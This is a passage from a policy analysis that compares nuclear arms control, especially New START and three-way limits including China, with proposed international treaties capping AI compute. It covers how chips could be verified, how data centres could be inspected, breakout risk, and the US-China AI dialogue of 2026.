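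Tying US and Russian limits to the size of China's arsenal would postpone the problem of balancing three powers without solving it. If Russia and the United States each accepted a ceiling of 3,700 warheads that rose by one for every Chinese warhead above 1,000, both could go to 3,900 once China reached 1,200. Russia would gain 200 warheads because of a build-up that barely threatens it, and the United States would be no closer to matching the two combined. If only the American ceiling rose, Russia would lose equality with the United States.

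The threshold also has to be based on a count that both sides trust. If it had been set at 300 warheads in 2020, both countries would have been released from their limits under SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal, but not under the Pentagon's. A threshold based on silos would be more reliable because both governments can count them by satellite, though it would miss growth in mobile missiles and submarines.

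The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits on battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan, in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower limit from the start. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with holding back competition in large warships until Japan abandoned them in the mid-1930s.

The same ratio would allow China 2,220 warheads if the other two had 3,700 each, far more than the Pentagon has ever projected for 2035. A ratio of 4:4:1 would allow 925. China might like the number and still refuse the treaty. Acton distinguishes between choosing a small force, as China did for decades, and signing a treaty that makes it permanently inferior. Beijing's demand that the larger powers cut first suggests that limits that narrowed the gap over time would have a better chance, but the United States would have to accept a shrinking share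 of the combined total.

Under a common ceiling, the United States, Russia and China would have the same limit on a broad group of weapons and could choose what to build within it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes a version that would cover both nuclear and conventional missiles with ranges above 500 km. China has many conventional missiles of this kind, so it could join as an equal without first building a nuclear force as large as America's.

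But these are the missiles China would use in a war over Taiwan, and a limit low enough to matter to the United States would reduce their number. Any limit Beijing would accept might be too high to restrain anyone. Inspectors would also have to visit conventional bases, where they would see more, and disputes about range, like the one over Russia's 9M729, would return.

Limiting only launchers best suits the theory of transparency, because countries can do most of the checking by satellite. China is also much closer to the others in launchers than in warheads. It has about 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, while under New START's counting rules the United States had 800 launchers and bombers in 2022 and Russia had 759. Under a common ceiling of 700, the United States would remove 100, Russia 59, and China could add 225.

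A launcher limit is weak because it does not restrict how many warheads each missile carries. If China put three on each of 475 missiles, it would have 1,425. The United States and the Soviet Union both put multiple warheads on their missiles after the SALT agreement of 1972 capped their launchers. The United States and Russia could also load their stored warheads without breaking the limit, so China would have little protection against their larger reserves. Mobile launchers would remain hard to count unless China agreed to display them to satellites from time to time.

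Woolf expects the three countries to get further with talks on stability and practical steps to prevent accidents than with numerical limits. She notes that Washington and Moscow took more than fifty years to develop their methods and agreed to deep reductions only after their political relationship had improved. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi also propose starting with practical measures, because the three governments say they support arms control but disagree about its purpose and preconditions.

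This order has some precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they limited any missiles. China already exchanges launch notices with Russia, so a similar arrangement with the United States would require little of it. But early steps do not always lead to later ones, and all three arsenals could keep growing while officials discussed hotlines. Risk reduction is also easy to interrupt, as China showed when it ended its talks with Washington because of US arms sales to Taiwan.

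The designs that require the least from China are the easiest to start, and two of them could be combined. The United States and Russia could cap their own forces, allow those caps to rise if China builds more than an agreed number of missile silos, and separately pursue missile-launch notifications with Beijing. China would not have to accept limits or inspections, and it would know in advance how many silos it could build before its rivals' caps could rise. Russia would have to agree that China's decisions could raise the American cap, and the United States would have to accept a treaty with Russia alone, which the Trump administration has so far refused.

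## What the case says about negotiated limits on AI

Most proposals for international limits on AI borrow from nuclear agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI models. Artificial superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and the institute fears that it could wipe out humanity. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

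Nearly every country belongs to those two treaties, which forbid most or all of their members from owning a type of weapon. Under New START, two rivals kept huge arsenals and agreed to limit their size. The treaty is therefore a poor model for a ban on superintelligence, but a useful test of whether two competitors can hold each other to a numerical limit.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expected AI treaties to face many of the same verification problems as nuclear treaties. Inspectors would have to monitor companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and count items with both civilian and military uses across a whole country. Baker thought governments would accept less intrusion for AI because they gave AI security a low priority, but that this could change, and it partly has. AI came up at all three meetings between Trump and Xi in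 2026, but the agreements they announced include no inspections.

### Warheads and chips

An AI agreement needs a quantity to measure, and most proposals use compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a treaty could set its threshold in total operations or in operations per second.

The two thresholds, one on computing speed and one on total operations, work differently. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second and manages perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. (An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report runs above that size, until Trump revoked it.) If a treaty limited only speed, a developer could reach the same total by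 using 2,900 chips for 1,000 days. To enforce a limit on total operations, inspectors would need to know how long each chip had been working, and on what.

Runs of this size are hard to hide. With servers and cooling, 29,000 H100s draw about 40 megawatts, so satellites could spot the buildings, much like missile silos, and electricity records could confirm their use. But a developer could spread the work over 20 smaller sites, though the run would be slower. The chips are also small enough that a warehouse could hold thousands of them unpowered, as a depot holds stored warheads.

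Sales records could provide a starting inventory, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But if a country had bought two million H100s and the records missed 5% of them, the 100,000 missing chips could finish the run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A small hidden share of the chips could be enough to break the main rule under a cap on the largest training runs, whereas cheating on a small scale under New START gained a country almost nothing.

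*How to Catch a GPU* covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards could also do the forbidden work. It assesses only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial obstacles or objections about sovereignty. New START's negotiators had solved most of the technical problems of inspection, but political disputes still kept the inspectors out.

### A limit that weakens with time

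*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, while nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal parts to explain how it works, does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

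This objection is strong against a treaty that limits what models can do, but weaker against a limit on compute, because chips and electricity are physical too. New START's inspectors also counted physical objects, in their case covered warheads, rather than measuring harm. The count was useful because a warhead in 2026 could do about as much damage as one in 2011.

Compute has no such fixed relation to danger. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need an eighth of that in two years and about 1/180 in five. Over ten years, New START's original term, the requirement would fall by a factor of more than 30,000, so a fixed cap on compute would restrict capabilities less and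 less.

Negotiators could write a falling cap into the treaty, but they would have to guess the rate. If they expected the requirement to halve every year but it actually halved every eight months, after five years the cap would have fallen 32-fold and the requirement about 180-fold. The limit would be almost six times looser than they intended.

The requirement might fall more slowly under a cap, since researchers find improvements partly through large experiments. Some proposals would go further and restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might check such a rule, and acknowledges that its findings could help evaders. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the test ban, which also tries to stop countries from learning. AI experiments would be harder to detect, because a nuclear test of any size shakes the ground, while an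 experiment on a few hundred chips looks like ordinary office computing.

### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors in a data centre would need to confirm what the chips had been doing without seeing customers' data or the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An inspector could leave with a copy of the weights, and therefore the model, but could not leave with a warhead. This makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security more severe for AI, unless someone can build a check that reveals very little.

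*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for such checks, using a framework that draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which asks whether a country's declaration is correct and complete. An AI declaration would meet both tests if it truthfully described what each listed data centre did and left no data centre out. The study proposes six layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Much of the equipment did not exist when the study appeared.

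Both governments would also have to trust the equipment, as they would with the information barriers that nuclear researchers designed. AI chips have already raised this problem. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Beijing would presumably be at least as suspicious of a chip that openly reported to American inspectors.

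Governments could agree on AI limits without verification, but the precedents are mixed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and countries have violated it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret bioweapons programme for years after joining. New START's ceilings held up better without inspectors from 2023 to 2026, probably because satellites could still expose a large violation and each side had spare warheads it could load in response. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

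### Breakout in weeks

The chips already doing permitted work are AI's equivalent of the warheads that New START left in storage. A company with 100,000 H100s in one place could stop its other work and complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, without building or moving anything.

New START's data exchange took place every six months. If an AI agreement used the same schedule, a forbidden training run could begin and end between two reports. Monitoring would have to be nearly continuous to meet Robert Gates's standard of detecting a violation in time to respond.

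The other side could respond by starting its own run, and if it noticed after a week, it would be about a week behind. A week's delay in loading warheads would hardly matter between two countries that can both retaliate. In AI, the same delay would matter if the first country could use its new model to build a better one, and then a better one again, before the second caught up. Experts disagree about how fast that process could go, and its speed largely determines how strict the monitoring would have to be.

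Trained models are a second kind of reserve. A country can show that a missile silo is out of use by filling it with gravel and letting the other side inspect it, but it cannot show in the same way that it has deleted every copy of a model. A limit on training could therefore prevent new models but could not reliably remove existing ones.

### End dates and amendments

New START allowed only one extension, so the two governments had no simple way to continue its limits in 2026. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by lasting indefinitely unless a member left. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and its members made it permanent in 1995. But the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties had no end date, and both collapsed when one member withdrew. Removing the deadline prevents a treaty from lapsing by neglect, but it doesn't stop members from withdrawing.

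Changing the numbers is harder, because AI thresholds would need revision far more often than warhead limits did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls many of its thresholds a "best guess" that would need more study. It suggests leaving such details out of the main text, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

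That would avoid a US Senate vote on each revision, but it would also leave the most contested number to a committee. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission shows the risk, because it could settle nothing unless both governments agreed. If either country could block a lower compute cap, the cap would stay where it was and restrict less as training methods improved. The negotiators could instead have the cap fall each year unless both sides voted to hold it. A country that disliked the result would then have to object openly.

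### Companies and customers

Companies own most AI chips and the leading models, unlike nuclear warheads, which governments own. An AI treaty would bind states, which would then have to control their companies. Baker counts this as a similarity with nuclear agreements, because inspectors already visit commercial nuclear plants. Inspectors also visit private chemical factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

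Governments can already put strong pressure on AI companies. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the Trump administration had recently pressured Anthropic, an American developer, to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. A government that can do this during an emergency could probably enforce a cap. It is less certain that it would want to do so year after year against companies its economy depends on.

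Civilian use makes AI harder to limit than private ownership does. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in the journal *International Organization* in 2023 that a technology is hard to limit when its military and civilian uses look alike, so that inspectors have to look closely, and when it is used across much of the economy and the armed forces, so that close inspection exposes a great deal. Long-range missiles are easier to limit on both counts, because they have few civilian uses and are kept at a few bases. AI is hard to limit on both counts, since the same chips can serve a hospital, a weapons laboratory or a developer training a forbidden model.

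A treaty could reduce this problem by regulating only the largest training runs, which few companies can afford. Most businesses that use AI would then never meet an inspector. But the companies that train the largest models also run services for many customers, often on the same chips, so inspectors could not easily monitor the training without also seeing something of those services.

### Which country would be missing?

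Nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia left out China, the rising power. In AI, the two leading countries are the United States and China. Trump said in August that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and that China was second, according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). A deal between the two would therefore resemble the old American–Russian one in leaving out everyone else.

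That pair would have one advantage over Washington and Moscow, which could do little to stop China from producing its own nuclear material. Other countries mostly have to buy advanced AI chips, so the two leaders and the handful of countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment could restrict the supply. The leaders would need to stop their own partners from helping others evade the limits. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, and the United States has many such ties.

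Over time the outsiders would need fewer chips. If the compute required for a given model kept halving every eight months, then after about four and a half years a country with 1% of the leaders' chips could build what the leaders could build at the start. The third power in AI might therefore be a middle-sized state, or a company that had moved abroad.

An agreement between the United States and its allies would be more like New START in its last years, because it would leave out China. But it would limit less of the threat than New START did at first, when Russia was still America's main nuclear rival. A closer parallel would be a Cold War cap agreed by the United States and Britain that excluded the Soviet Union. It might have made both members' weapons safer, but it would have done nothing about the race that led them to want limits.

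Even the two leaders in AI, the United States and China, lack the rough equality that helped Washington and Moscow agree on matching ceilings. Suppose the United States had four million advanced chips and China one million. An equal cap of two million would make the United States give up half its chips, while China could double its own. Capping each country at its present level would formalize China's inferiority, which Beijing has always rejected for nuclear weapons. A rule against training runs above a certain size would avoid both problems, since the same limit would apply to both countries regardless of how many chips they had, though the country with more chips could still carry out more of the permitted runs.

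Inspections might also be unequal. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company develops AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will be used to build far stronger AI and threatens war. The two countries then agree to let Chinese monitors check that American AI development is slow. China might receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains in return for letting American companies keep their lead.

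New START's inspections broke down even though they applied equally to both sides, and an arrangement in which only one country allowed inspections would be more fragile. The scenario makes such an arrangement plausible by assuming that the alternative is nuclear war, a much stronger motive than either government has had in 2026.

### Does one outsider make limits futile?

Critics of New START argued that restraint by the leaders only helps those outside the agreement, and this argument applies directly to AI. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* notes that China's ICBM force grew by 88% while America's shrank by 11% under the treaty, and concludes that Russia and China expanded despite American restraint.

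The percentages are right but make the change look more dangerous than it was. The United States went from 450 missiles to 400 and still has far more nuclear warheads than China. If Zhang is right about why China chose a larger force, American restraint neither caused the build-up nor made it possible. The treaty did limit Russia, which had by far the largest arsenal facing the United States.

The reply to the critics is that leaders can limit themselves while they are well ahead, gain something from each other, and drop the limits if the outsider comes too close. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026) made such a case for keeping the ceilings another year while the United States prepared for China's nuclear growth.

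The reply depends on the size of the lead and how fast it disappears. The United States has about 3,000 more warheads than China. If China added 100 a year and the United States none, China would need about 30 years to catch up. A lead in AI is better measured in time. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, and under the limits it advances at a fraction *r* of the outsider's speed. The gap closes by 1 − *r* months every month, so the lead lasts

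*L* ÷ (1 − *r*) months.

| Leader's speed under the limits | A six-month lead lasts | A two-year lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 2 years |
| Half the outsider's | 1 year | 4 years |
| 80% of the outsider's | 2½ years | 10 years |

A full stop would use up a short lead almost at once, while a modest slowdown could last for years. In the formula, the outsider's speed does not depend on the leader's. In practice, an outsider learns from the leader's published work and products, and perhaps by stealing its secrets, so it would probably slow down too if the leader did. The lead would then last longer than the table shows.

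Washington can also try to slow China's AI progress directly, an option it did not have with warheads. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

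These controls could let the United States keep a self-imposed limit for longer, but they also make a joint limit harder to reach. China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own industry, which Bessent thinks is probably many years behind. The more chips China makes for itself, the less anyone can learn from foreign sales records about how many it has. Easier access to American chips would be the obvious concession to offer Beijing, but it would increase the stock that the agreement was meant to limit.

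The futility argument is strongest for those who fear superintelligence most. They worry that any developer could lose control of a superintelligent system, and an outsider that builds one two years late could cause the same disaster. Limits among the leaders would then buy time for safety research but would not remove the threat. The argument is weaker if the danger is that a rival gains a military advantage, because leaders who keep a margin are fairly safe.

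This is why some draft treaties deal with outsiders in a way New START never did. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft whose members must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to prevent development in countries that have not joined. The quoted treaty article does not define those measures. Export controls would clearly qualify, and sabotage or military force might. A treaty that threatened outsiders could push them to join or to work in secret.

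*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also finds a gap in the case for such a treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but much less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must adopt one now.

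### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

AI was also a prominent subject when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new consultation channels were. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and said the meeting had moved AI into a more practical discussion between the two governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the two sides to look for basic terms in their next talks, such as a definition of a "frontier" (most advanced) model. That would be a useful start, since the lack of an agreed definition was a weakness of the Moscow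 Treaty.

On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that experts saw room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

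Trump and Xi approved the alert channel in Washington later that week and set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) calls it the "AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, not just for machines that surpass people. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text does not use it.

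The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents may be a better comparison for the alert channel than the Cold War hotline, which some commentators chose. The convention specifies what a country must report, and when, after an accident that could spread radiation abroad. Governments negotiated it within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had been slow to disclose. Berkowitz found it unclear which AI incidents would qualify for an alert, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

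In Washington, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted Trump's remark as continued opposition to new safeguards. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

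China rejects nuclear limits while it is behind, but on AI the United States, which leads, has objected more loudly. Although a freeze would protect the American lead, Trump may expect that lead to grow, or expect China to cheat. Xi risks little with his position while Washington refuses, and he has not publicly proposed a number that China would accept. China's support for human control of AI does not commit it to a cap, just as its support for a world without nuclear weapons has not committed it to limits on its arsenal.

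On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways to test advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

AI came up again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met before their summit with Putin. Trump told NBC that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. The three leaders' joint declaration does not mention AI.

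The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

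Checking compliance with either rule would be harder than counting warheads, because a drone that waits for a human order can look the same as one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. For now the understanding is closer to the unverified 1991 pledges on tactical nuclear weapons than to anything in New START. Those pledges worked as well as they did because both presidents already wanted to get rid of many of the weapons. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the main unresolved issues.
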